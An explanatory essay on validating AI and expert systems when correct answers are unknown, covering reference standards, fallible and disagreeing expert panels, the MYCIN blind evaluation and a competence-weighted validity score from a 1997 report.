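# Validating a system against fallible experts when the correct behaviour is unknown

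## When the correct behaviour cannot be consulted

Validating a system means finding out how well it does the job its builders intended. When the correct answers are known, evaluators can count how often the system gives them. For many expert tasks, such as diagnosing an illness or judging a loan, nobody has a list of correct answers, so the usual substitute is to ask experts. But experts make mistakes, hesitate and contradict one another, so a score based on their answers needs interpreting before it can be used as a measure of the system. The builders of rule-based "expert systems" faced this problem in the 1970s, and medical statisticians face it whenever a new diagnostic test appears.

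One example is acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a sudden lung failure in which the lungs fill with fluid for reasons other than heart trouble. About 35% of patients die of it. In *Deep learning to detect acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest radiographs*, Sjoding, Taylor and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to find signs of ARDS on X-rays. On a test set of 413 images, the network flagged 83.0% of those that showed ARDS and cleared 88.3% of those that did not.

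The percentages measure how often the program is right only if the images were correctly labelled as showing ARDS or not. The review *The Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome (ARDS)* explains that doctors recognise the syndrome by a set of clinical and imaging criteria, and that no single specific test confirms it. *Beyond Berlin*, another 2026 review, also finds no definitive biomarker or gold-standard scan. So at least six physicians read each of the 413 images, and a statistical model combined their readings into one label.

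Physicians often disagree about whether an X-ray shows ARDS. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Sjoding and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.13 for intensive-care doctors looking for ARDS on X-rays, and 0.27 for the coordinators of ARDS research. In their own test set, all six physicians saw ARDS on 27 images and none saw it on 155, which apparently leaves 231 images, more than half, with split readings. Zimatore, Jabaudon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of the Radiographic Assessment of Lung Edema Score*, still call identifying the defining X-ray sign "poorly reproducible even among trained clinicians".

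The 83.0% is therefore the share of images collectively labelled ARDS by the physicians that the network also labelled ARDS. If the physicians wrongly labelled an image ARDS, it counted as a failure for the network when the network was right and as a success when the network made the same mistake. The counts don't distinguish these cases from real failures and successes.

### Verification and validation

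Software engineers distinguish between verifying and validating a finished program. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993), a survey of how developers tested expert systems, sums up verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system". Verification checks the program against a written specification. Validation assesses whether the program's decisions are good, given what its users need.

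For a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, the second question is hardly more difficult than the first. A published standard specifies what the compiler must do, and a single legal program that it translates wrongly is enough to show it invalid. An expert system has no such standard. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe it as both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge, and models are never perfect. Even if the system's code has no errors, it can carry out a rule that is mistaken.

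Meseguer and Preece, in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems with Formal Specifications*, attribute the lack of a requirements document to the lack of a shared understanding of the task among users, experts and builders. The tasks are hard to define precisely, and the parties describe them in different languages. Builders therefore make a prototype and revise it until it seems to satisfy the implicit requirements. They can still verify some properties, such as that no two rules contradict each other, but a consistent rule base can be wrong throughout, just as a numerical program can run without overflow and compute the wrong number.

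Meseguer and Preece also argue that, strictly speaking, no validation is possible without a specification. Early developers who compared a program with human performers did have an unstated specification, which was that the program should emulate those performers. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who wanted to know whether the program's answers were correct, because emulating an expert includes emulating the expert's mistakes.

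Their remedy is to write formal specifications anyway, which works for parts of a task. For example, a diagnostic system must not ignore a cause that could kill the patient, however unlikely, and a system that recommends treatment must not prescribe a dangerous dose. Such rules exclude some bad answers but don't identify the right diagnosis for a particular patient. Meseguer and Preece report that when a domain is so ill-defined that "correct" has no settled meaning, developers usually approximate the correct solution by a consensus of several experts.

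### The target behaviour as a relation

Jantke, Knauf and Abel formalised the problem in *A TURING Test Scenario to Estimate an AI System's Validity* (Kyushu University technical report, March 1997). Let I be the set of admissible inputs and O the set of possible outputs. The target behaviour is a relation R ⊆ I × O, the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable answer to x.

Because R is a relation rather than a function, it can pair one input with several answers. Jantke and colleagues observe that inputs usually do have several answers in the fields where people apply AI: a set of symptoms has multiple interpretations, and most chess positions offer more than one reasonable move. If treatments a and b are both defensible for patient x, then (x, a) and (x, b) both belong to R, and an examiner whose answer sheet lists only a will wrongly mark a system down for choosing b.

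Two more sets complete the picture. The system behaviour S contains the input-answer pairs that the system under test produces. Expert knowledge, E, contains the pairs that an expert, or a group of experts, would endorse. Validity is the fit between S and R. A perfect fit would be S = R, with the system able to produce every acceptable answer to every input, but for most purposes that is more than anyone needs. Jantke and colleagues offer two weaker conditions:

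- consistency: S ⊆ R, so every answer the system gives is acceptable;
- completeness: π_I(S) = π_I(R), where π_I keeps only the inputs from a set of pairs, so the system has an answer for every input that has an acceptable one.

A chess program that plays one sound move in every position is both consistent and complete, even if it overlooks other sound moves. Neither condition is much use alone, because a program that never answers is trivially consistent and one that answers everything at random may well be complete.

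Checking any of this requires R, which is, in the words of the 1997 report, "not available as a yardstick". R can still be well defined. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, so a formal rule exists for deciding whether any move belongs to a winning strategy, but nobody has found a usable one. In other fields, R may also change over time. The builders of an expert system seldom have R because, if they had a correct model of the domain, they would have built the system from it and needed no experts.

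The available option is to compare S with E, which gives a validity estimate. Jantke and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may endorse a wrong pair, that experts may contradict each other, and that an expert cannot notice an error the system shares. Their report sets out conditions that a competent team of experts would have to meet, and a blind test in which experts rate anonymous answers, including their own. Its main argument for relying on experts is that in most cases there seems to be no other way.

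The report also notes a limit to this argument. Nobody should judge an arithmetic program by how closely it matches the way people calculate, because a program that calculated as people do would probably be faulty.

### Answers that are costly, late or missing

Whether there is another way depends on why the correct answer is missing. Sometimes it exists but is hard to obtain. Apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, is visible in tissue under a microscope, but dentists won't cut sections from a living patient's jaw to test a program. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, describe a series of 67 teeth from human cadavers in which tissue sections showed which sites were diseased. A single digital X-ray view revealed 27% of the diseased sites, and a three-dimensional cone-beam scan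 revealed 89%. The scan is a much better substitute for tissue than the X-ray, and dentists already order it for some patients.

Only eight of the 44 dental AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary examined used an independent source for the correct answer. Another 34 either used a human reading of the same image the program saw or left the origin of their labels unclear. The difference can be large. One commercial family of programs found 92.3% of lesions when judged against readers of the same images, but 47.9% when judged against blinded readers of cone-beam scans. Different patients or program versions may account for some of that gap. Still, researchers who could have obtained a better answer should not claim that none existed.

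Investigators often don't need to use the costly method on every case. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates diagnostic tests, recommends in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) applying that method to part of the sample when using it on the whole is impractical. Investigators might check every case on which the new test and a cheaper comparison method disagree, plus a random selection of those on which they agree. The simple formulas then give biased results, so a statistician has to correct for the unchecked cases.

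In other tasks, the correct answer becomes known later. A program that predicts bankruptcy can be checked after a year, when it is known whether the firm failed. But outcomes can mislead when experts influenced them. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of a bank whose expert forecasts trouble for a company and withdraws its credit. A year later, the company is in trouble, partly because of the forecast. They also mention a system that advises whether to bid for contracts. Past awards cannot be used as the correct answers, because a company never wins a contract it did not bid for.

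With ARDS, spending more money or waiting longer does not establish the correct diagnosis. Whether the patient survives does not settle it, because among the 236 ventilated patients whom Zimatore and colleagues studied, 41% of those with ARDS died in hospital, but so did 22% of those without. Endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, is similarly difficult. Surgery, with or without laboratory examination of the tissue, was long the accepted standard for diagnosis. According to *The problem with the 'truth'*, a 2026 discussion of AI for this disease, the known limitations of both approaches have left doctors unsure what the gold standard is. If developers instead train a network on one radiologist's labels, it may just replicate that radiologist's opinion.

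In this last case, where the correct answer never becomes available, validation depends on experts, who can at least be well informed. In *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, specialists from several disciplines retrospectively diagnosed 430 patients using much more than the chest X-ray. A neural network that saw only the X-ray agreed with their diagnoses for 71.0% of one patient group and 72.6% of the other, about the same as radiologists reading the same images. Because the specialists had more information than the network or the radiologists, their diagnoses are a better standard than another reading of the X-ray, though still a fallible one.

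### Reference standards and the basic measures

A reference standard is whatever one scores the system's answers against. Machine-learning researchers usually call it "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object to that term because people construct every such standard through a series of choices. In a well-known dataset of mushrooms, the compilers filed species of unknown edibility under "poisonous", and later users can no longer tell which ones those were. Another team trained a program to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When they regrouped the same pixels into five broader types and retrained, accuracy rose to 92%. In the notation above, they had changed O, and with it R. Högberg and colleagues extend the point to direct measurement, but it is weaker there, because choosing a camera's resolution is a smaller problem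 than guessing at a disease from a picture that may not show it.

The FDA guidance defines a reference standard as the method "considered to be the best available" for establishing whether a condition is present. The medical and regulatory community determines what qualifies through its opinion and practice.

The basic measures all come from one table of counts. In the study by Zimatore and colleagues, trained raters scored each patient's X-rays from 0 to 48 for the extent and density of the cloudy areas that fluid produces. Other physicians decided, without reference to these scores, who had ARDS. If a score of 20 or more counts as positive, the percentages in the study imply these numbers of patients:

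| | Physicians: ARDS | Physicians: no ARDS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 20 or more | 78 | 24 | 102 |
| Score below 20 | 14 | 120 | 134 |
| Total | 92 | 144 | 236 |

The following figures assume that the physicians were right about every patient. Prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive, is 92/236, or 39%. Sensitivity, the share of truly positive cases that the score labels correctly, is 78/92, or 85%. Specificity, the share of truly negative cases that the score labels correctly, is 120/144, or 83%. Accuracy, the share of all cases labelled correctly, is (78 + 120)/236, or 84%.

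Accuracy alone can make a system look better than it is when prevalence is low. O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that 95 to 98% of American firms do not go bankrupt in a given year. A program that declares every firm sound will be right at least 95% of the time and have a specificity of 100%, but its sensitivity will be zero because it misses every bankruptcy.

Without the assumption that the physicians were right, the counts stay the same, but the 84% measures only agreement, which is how often the two sources give the same answer, correct or not. When the comparison method is not a reference standard, the FDA wants investigators to replace the terms sensitivity and specificity with "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", which they calculate in the same way. The FDA also warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong, and that when they disagree, the new one is not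 necessarily at fault. These percentages also depend on which source is used as the comparison. The score was high for 78 of the 92 patients whom the physicians diagnosed with ARDS (85%), while the physicians diagnosed ARDS in 78 of the 102 patients with a high score (76%).

If no reference standard exists, the FDA allows a panel, a group of experts whose judgements together supply the standard, to draw up diagnostic criteria, preferably before the study collects any specimens. Investigators may then report sensitivity and specificity under that constructed standard. ARDS has agreed criteria of this sort, the Berlin definition, so Zimatore and colleagues report a sensitivity. But a physician must still decide whether a cloudy X-ray meets those criteria, so the 84% is best called apparent accuracy, meaning accuracy scored against an imperfect reference standard. The score may be right about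 the disease more or less often than that, and the table doesn't show which.

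## How far experts' knowledge can stand in for the correct behaviour

Agreement with experts is evidence that a system is valid only to the extent that the experts know the right answers. Jantke and colleagues set out exactly what experts would have to know, and what one could then conclude about a system that gives the same answers.

### Consistency, completeness and competence

Like a system, an individual expert must be consistent (E ⊆ R) and complete (π_I(E) = π_I(R)), and can be both without knowing every acceptable answer.

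A team has to know more. If its members' knowledge is E1, E2, …, En, the team is competent when

E1 ∪ E2 ∪ … ∪ En = R.

At least one member must know each acceptable answer, and no member may endorse an unacceptable one. This is far stricter than everyday competence, because one false belief held by any member means the equation no longer holds. A year later, *Fundamental Considerations of Competence Assessment for Validation* (Knauf, Jantke and colleagues, 1998) relaxed the definition. There, a team is competent if its pooled knowledge is consistent and complete, and "omniscient" if the union of its members' knowledge equals R.

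The change matters because the two halves of the equation justify different verdicts. If the union lies inside R, any answer that some expert endorses is acceptable, so evaluators can trust a pass. If R lies inside the union, any answer that no expert endorses is unacceptable, so they can trust a fail. Competence in the 1998 sense guarantees only the first half, so a team that knew one good treatment per patient would fail a system for prescribing a different good one. That is presumably why the 1998 paper still assumes an omniscient team for testing a system.

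### The argument from resemblance

The case for validating a system against experts then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The team is competent.
2. The system, when questioned systematically, behaves like the team.
3. So the system probably fits R, meaning that it is consistent and complete.

Jantke and colleagues regard such a result as a "strong indication" of validity, and think that intuitively nothing better could be imagined. If the system's answers stayed within the team's knowledge on every possible input, the consistency part would follow, because S ⊆ E1 ∪ … ∪ En and E1 ∪ … ∪ En = R give S ⊆ R. The word "probably" is needed because testing doesn't cover every possible input.

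Choosing the questions well helps only up to a point. In *Towards TCS Concepts for Characterizing Expertise in Learning Systems Validation*, Grieser, Jantke and Lange examined programs that learn a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Each function has infinitely many inputs and any human test is finite, so a verdict on such a program is always approximate. They modelled the tester's expertise as an oracle, an imaginary source that correctly answers one kind of yes-or-no question, possibly including questions that no computer could settle. They proved that for any such oracle, there is a learnable class of functions for which it cannot generate complete test data. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a hospital's patients, who are not an infinite class of functions, but it gives reason to doubt that a good enough expert would always know what to ask.

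Still, this is the lesser problem, because evaluators can usually reduce the uncertainty in the second premise by asking the system more questions, but they can't make the team competent that way.

### Whether the team is competent

Experts hold false beliefs, and their opinions change. Knauf, Tsuruta and colleagues observe in *The Power of Experience* (2004) that experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier opinions, even in the same context, because of misinterpretations, mistakes or new insights. Suppose a doctor endorses a treatment for a patient in March and rejects it for an identical patient in September. Unless R changed in between, the doctor was wrong on one of the two occasions, but the two ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

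Knauf and colleagues wanted to save experts' time by storing the best-rated answers of past panels in a database. But they insist that the current panel rate a stored answer again whenever it differs from the system's, because the stored knowledge may be out of date and somebody has to take responsibility for the verdict, which nobody would do for a rating other people gave years ago. Rating the answer again keeps the reference standard current but doesn't make the new rating more accurate than the old one.

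Some correct answers are unknown even to experts. Jantke and colleagues are sure that many chess positions have a good move that no expert has found, and they think it senseless to call a chess program invalid for not knowing it. That is fair to a program that misses such a move, but a program that plays one is harder to validate, because it goes beyond what the experts know.

A case from computer science in October 2026 shows that experts can lack the correct answer to a question in their own field. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational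 Complexity, a blog by two theorists, explains that researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis by the time OpenAI released a proof that it is false. The proof gives a faster algorithm. Theorists in the field had called the assumption a hypothesis, so they had not claimed to know it was true. But if a panel of them had been asked for such an algorithm a year earlier, they could not have supplied one, although one existed. Here a proof settled the question, which rarely happens with a diagnosis.

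The most basic difficulty is that checking the team's competence requires R, which is unavailable. Jantke and colleagues therefore use their equation in reverse. They say that every team implicitly determines its own area of competence, and they estimate R by the union of what the members know. This is a reasonable estimate. But if the union also defines what the team is competent in, every team is competent, even one whose members' beliefs are false, and the first premise holds regardless of the experts' quality.

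Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, describe one gap between the correct behaviour, R, and the experts' knowledge, and another between the experts' knowledge and the system. Their method addresses the second gap, and they write that "earthly creatures like humans" cannot bridge the first. Asking a second team of experts to examine the first team would not solve the problem, because someone would have to examine the second team too. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, calls this an infinite monitoring chain.

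He also shows that disagreement provides a partial check, because two experts who answer the same test differently cannot both be entirely right. If they agree on everything, any score from zero to full marks remains possible. The counts of their answers can sometimes provide more information. On 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, a benchmark's creators declared ten ties and GPT-4 declared three. Corrada-Emmanuel calculated, without using an answer key, that at least one of the graders must have scored no better than about 46% on at least one of the three possible verdicts (first answer better, second better, tie).

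So disagreement between experts can set an upper limit on how accurate the group is, but agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. The upper limit also depends on each question having exactly one right answer, because if R allows several, two experts can disagree and both be right.

### Union, majority and intersection

When team members give different answers, "behaves like the team" can mean several things. Suppose there are four questions, a to d, and a1 means answer 1 to question a. The set of acceptable answers is R = {a1, a2, b1, c1, d1}, with two for question a and one for each of the others. Three experts and two systems answer as follows.

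| | a | b | c | d | Answers in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3/4 |
| Expert E2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/4 |
| Expert E3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/4 |
| Good system | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 |
| Poor system | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 |

An evaluator who doesn't have R can build a stand-in from the experts' answers in at least three ways. The union contains every answer that any expert endorses: {a1, a2, b1, b2, c1, c2, d2}. The majority set contains the answers that at least two of the three experts endorse: {a1, b1, c1, d2}. The intersection contains only what all three endorse: {d2}.

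| Scored against | Good system | Poor system |
|---|---|---|
| R | 4/4 | 1/4 |
| Union | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Majority | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Intersection | 0/4 | 1/4 |

None of the three stand-ins ranks the good system above the poor one. The union is too generous, because it includes every expert's private mistakes. The poor system makes E3's mistake on b and E2's on c, gets full marks, and is right less often than the weakest of the experts. This is a problem for the 1998 paper, in which Knauf and colleagues conclude that the best a validation can certify is that a system is at least as competent as a specified team. Full marks against the union don't certify even that. (In their actual test the experts rate each answer, so E1 and E2 would have a chance to reject b2.)

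Taking the majority removes the private mistakes b2 and c2. The result is the best of the three as a list of answers, with three of its four pairs in R. But taking the majority also removes a2, which is correct though less popular, so the good system loses a mark.

Here the intersection contains one answer, which is wrong even though everyone accepts it. Even where unanimous answers are mostly right, there may be too few of them to be useful. In the ARDS test set, all six physicians gave the same reading on only 182 of the 413 images.

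Researchers who use a majority rule often don't apply it strictly. In *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules*, a study of software that finds small growths in the lungs, five radiologists with between 2 and 21 years of experience independently marked nodules on CT scans. The reference standard included only nodules that at least three of them had marked. The researchers treated those marked by one or two as indeterminate and put them on an exclusion list. A program is therefore not penalised for reporting a minority finding, whether it is right, like a2, or wrong, like b2. But a nodule that all five radiologists overlooked is on neither list, so if a program found it, the finding would presumably count as a false alarm.

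### Errors that everyone shares

The bad rankings in the example all come from question d. If the three experts had endorsed d1, with everything else unchanged, the good system would have beaten the poor one by 4/4 to 3/4 against the union, 3/4 to 1/4 against the majority and 1/4 to 0/4 against the intersection. The experts' private mistakes and their neglect of a2 would still have distorted the scores, but the ranking would have been correct.

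Comparing the system with the experts cannot reveal an error that they all share. If a pair (x, y) lies outside R but every expert endorses it and the system produces it, then the union, the majority and the intersection all count it as correct. From the answers alone, question d looks exactly like one that everybody got right. The only sign of the experts' error is the good system's d1, which looks like a mistake by the system.

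Jantke and colleagues accept that a method based on the union of the experts' knowledge cannot, by its nature, go beyond that knowledge.

It is hard to measure how often this happens among human experts when the correct behaviour is unknown, but easier to measure it among AI models on questions with known answers. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) took 200 questions from each of four sets of financial questions, most of them professional exam items. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each question in its original form and in altered versions, for example reworded, translated or with the options reordered. They compared how consistently a model gave the same answer with whether that answer was right.

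Going by their counts, about 34% of the unsteady answers were wrong, against 6% of the steady ones. Keeping only the steady answers would have cut the error rate by about a third. But most answers were steady, so this would still have certified 60% of all the errors (1,213 of 2,014) as correct. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version.

Asking a second model did not reliably solve the problem. Of the 4,264 items that both models answered, Zhang and colleagues found 159 on which both were consistently wrong, compared with about 45 expected if the models had failed independently. Two language models trained on much the same text may be more alike than two doctors, so these figures shouldn't be applied to a medical panel. But doctors read the same textbooks and may also share errors, and how much those errors distort a system's measured accuracy depends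 on how often they occur.

### The reply, and two rules for choosing experts

Jantke and colleagues concede that validating a system with the same source of knowledge used to build it seems useless at first. Their main reply is that there is usually no other way. That is a good reason to consult experts, but it doesn't suggest that the experts are close to R.

They offer three further reasons. Experts who receive proper guidance can contribute more than they themselves expect. Competence is unevenly spread, so one expert may be strong where another is weak. And in some fields, such as chess, contradictory strategies can both be acceptable. The second of these seems the most important, because it gives a way for a panel to catch an individual's mistake. It leads fairly directly to their two rules, which they want evaluators to follow as far as possible:

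- involve experts with different views of the field, whose opinions may be contrary;
- involve experts who took no part in designing the system.

The first rule can expose an error that experts share. Suppose a fourth expert joins the example and answers {a2, b1, c1, d1}, which is all correct. The experts now disagree on question d, which gives an evaluator a reason to look into it. The union now includes d1, so the good system's score rises to 4/4. But the poor system still scores 4/4, because adding experts never removes a wrong answer from the union. d2 also still wins a vote by three to one, so someone has to work out which answer is correct.

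The second rule covers designers who validate their own systems, a case in which, according to Jantke and colleagues, a shared defect is certain. If the builders had copied their rules from E3, E3 would approve all four answers, while E1 and E2 would correctly object to b2. Outsiders would be less useful if the builders had copied E1. E2 and E3 would then object to the correct answers on a, b and c. They would also accept the wrong answer on d because they share E1's false belief, even though they took no part in the design.

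Both rules take a lot of experts' time, and experts are busy. In 2004, Knauf and colleagues proposed replacing a missing expert with a software agent that would give the answers of whichever other expert had most resembled the absent one in the past. This might keep a validation on schedule, but it works against the first rule because the agent fills a place on the panel without adding an independent view.

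## A blind panel test that scores a system's validity

In 1997, Jantke and colleagues proposed a blind test adapted from one that Stanford researchers had carried out about two decades earlier. The Stanford test evaluated MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antimicrobial drugs to give for serious infections.

### The MYCIN evaluation

Meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, can kill quickly, so doctors often choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the microbe. More than one prescription may be reasonable. An earlier evaluation of MYCIN, on bloodstream infections, had encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the study was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a second, blinded evaluation, first published in 1979.

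A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten past patients with meningitis. The cases were difficult and deliberately varied, with at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial infection. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from a written summary of the case up to the start of treatment. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student, none of them connected with the project. They could consult any book and take as long as they liked. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

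Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the treatment of meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. For each case, they first wrote their own recommendation, then classified each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a uniform format, and the evaluators did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. The eight evaluators produced 800 assessments.

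| Prescriber | Assessments of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
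| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65%, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Its lead over the best specialist was only two assessments out of 80, and all the assessments concerned the same ten patients. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers did not all do equally well, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that MYCIN's prescriptions were about as acceptable as the specialists'.

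The evaluators rejected more than a third of MYCIN's advice, but they rejected even more of the specialists' advice. Without that comparison, MYCIN's score of 65% would have looked poor. The evaluators rejected so much advice partly because they disagreed among themselves. In one case four evaluators prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four prescribed penicillin with chloramphenicol and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone and many or most evaluators wanted two drugs. The penicillin would have worked each time, so the dispute was apparently about how cautious a doctor should be before the microbe is known.

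The last column of the table uses a different reference standard, the microbe that the laboratory eventually identified, and it ranks the prescribers differently from the evaluators. Faculty 1 had the best ratings of any human but missed a treatable microbe, while Faculty 5 had the worst ratings of any specialist and missed none. The evaluators may still be right, because a doctor can avoid missing anything by prescribing too much. The physicians who treated the patients never missed a microbe, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

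Yu and colleagues kept the people who solved the cases apart from the people who judged them. None of the ten answers was an evaluator's own, and an answer that reflected a habit peculiar to Stanford would have scored well only if outsiders accepted it. The separation required a second group of busy specialists, even though three of the Stanford faculty would have qualified as evaluators by the study's own criteria. The study stopped at ten cases because of the demands on the evaluators' time.

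### The 1997 procedure

Jantke and colleagues have the same panel answer the test cases and rate the answers. Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel (2002), in *A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, name this as one of two main differences from the MYCIN test. The other is that their method allows for experts being more competent on some cases than on others. They expect to learn a good deal about the experts from their ratings of one another's anonymous answers.

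The procedure has four steps:

1. The n experts and the system each answer the same m cases. An expert who cannot solve a case may answer "unknown".
2. The organisers remove the names and shuffle the answers, preferably within each case, so that the experts can compare the answers to it.
3. Each expert rates every answer, including the system's and their own, as correct (1) or incorrect (0), and marks each rating as sure (1) or unsure (0). An expert may also decline to rate an answer, which counts as unsure.
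4. The organisers compute the scores.

Scoring begins with an estimate of each expert's competence on each case. It has five components, all between 0 and 1:

- **self-estimation**: half a point for giving an answer other than "unknown", plus half a point times the share of the other n answers that the expert was willing to rate;
- **certainty**: the share of the other n answers that the expert rated as "sure";
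- **consistency**: 1 if the expert rated their own answer correct, otherwise 0;
- **stability**: 1 if the expert was sure of that rating, otherwise 0;
- **rating by others**: of the sure ratings that the other experts gave this expert's answer, the share that were "correct".

Expert i's competence on the case is then

cpt_i = 1/6 self-estimation + 1/6 certainty + 1/6 consistency + 1/6 stability + 1/3 rating by others.

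Let r_i be expert i's rating of the system's answer and c_i the certainty of that rating. The system's local validity, its score on case t, is the average of the sure ratings, weighted by competence:

v(t) = Σ (cpt_i × c_i × r_i) / Σ (cpt_i × c_i),

where both sums run over the n human experts. Global validity is the mean of the local scores over all m cases. The system counts as valid if this mean reaches a threshold, v_min, which depends on the field and the users.

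Both kinds of validity are estimates in the sense used so far, because every number in them comes from the experts. Jantke and colleagues add that a plain mean is often insufficient because some cases matter more than others, so they suggest also weighting the cases. Without these weights, a fatal recommendation could lower a medical program's score no more than a clumsy one.

### One case, worked through

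Suppose three experts and a system answer one case. Experts 1 and 2 answer A, expert 3 and the system answer B, and B is correct. Every expert is sure of every rating and accepts only their own answer.

| | Answer | First four components | Rating by others | Competence | Rating of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | A | 1 each | 1/2 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | A | 1 each | 1/2 | 0.83 | 0 |
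| Expert 3 | B | 1 each | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

Expert 1 gets full marks on the first four components, which are worth 4/6. Expert 2 calls expert 1's answer correct and expert 3 calls it incorrect, so the rating by others is 1/2, which adds 1/6 for a total of 5/6, or 0.83. Neither colleague accepts expert 3's answer, so expert 3 stays at 4/6, or 0.67.

The system's local validity is 0.67 / (0.83 + 0.83 + 0.67) = 0.29. An unweighted vote would have given it 1/3, or 0.33. The system and expert 3 are right, but the weighting lowers the system's score because the other two experts make the same mistake.

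Jantke and colleagues mention in a footnote that the same formula could give a human expert a "validity", and leave it to psychologists whether anyone should do this. In the example, experts 1 and 2 would score 0.71 for their wrong answer. These figures are still worth computing because, like the specialists' 55.5% in the MYCIN study, they would indicate how high a score the panel's disagreements allow. If Yu and colleagues had set a threshold of 70% acceptable ratings, MYCIN and all nine human prescribers would have failed.

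### When nobody is sure

If all three experts mark their ratings of the system's answer as unsure, every c_i is 0, so local validity is 0/0 and the system has no score on the case. Similarly, if no colleague is sure about an expert's answer, that expert's rating by others is undefined, which leaves the expert's competence undefined too.

In 2004, Knauf and colleagues addressed a related problem, in which experts leave a validation before finishing it. They set the missing components of these experts' competence to 0, preferring to underestimate competence because overestimating it could let a wrong answer score too well. Evaluators could also set an undefined rating by others to 0, but the local validity would still be 0/0.

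An evaluator could leave the cases nobody is sure about out of the global mean, but these are probably the hardest cases, so the score would then describe the easier ones. Counting them as 0 would penalise the system for the panel's doubts. If a system scores 0.9 on eight cases and nobody is sure about two more, its global validity is 0.90 without those two cases and 0.72 if they count as 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would be judged valid only if the two cases were left out.

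The score is defined as long as one expert is sure, but if only one is, that expert alone decides it. If experts 1 and 2 in the worked example still thought B wrong but were unsure, the system's score would rise from 0.29 to 1. That score would be correct because B is right, but it would be the same if B were wrong. The case would also count as much in the global mean as one on which the whole panel was sure.

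### Confidence, agreement and equal weights

The authors divide the five components into three groups: what experts report about themselves, how they treat their own answers, and what others think of those answers. They give each group a third of the weight because they "did not find any reason" to make one more important than another.

This isn't a reason to think that the groups are equally informative, and it also depends on how the groups are formed. If the five components counted equally, the system in the worked example would score 0.31 instead of 0.29. If only the rating by others counted, expert 3 would have no weight and the system would score 0. Finding the best weights would require comparing the competence estimates with experts' performance on cases with known answers, and the 1997 report contains no such comparison.

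A bigger problem is that the formula largely measures confidence. An expert who answers every case, rates every answer, approves of their own answers and is always sure gets at least 0.67, even if all their colleagues say they are wrong. A second expert might mark every rating as unsure, while every colleague confidently calls their answers correct. This expert gets full marks for self-estimation, consistency and the rating by others, but nothing for certainty or stability, so the total is again 0.67. The formula scores the two as equally competent, but only the first expert's opinion of the system counts, because local validity leaves out unsure ratings.

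Jantke and colleagues reason that an expert who is more often certain whether an answer is correct is likely to be more competent. This may hold for experts who know their own limits, but the formula credits certainty equally whether the expert is right or wrong.

Only the rating by others draws on more than the expert's own opinion, and it measures agreement with the rest of the panel. It works if most of the panel is right, but when the majority is wrong, as in the worked example, the one expert who knows the answer gets the lowest weight. These ratings also count equally, so a colleague who knows nothing about the case can lower an expert's estimated competence as much as one who knows a lot.

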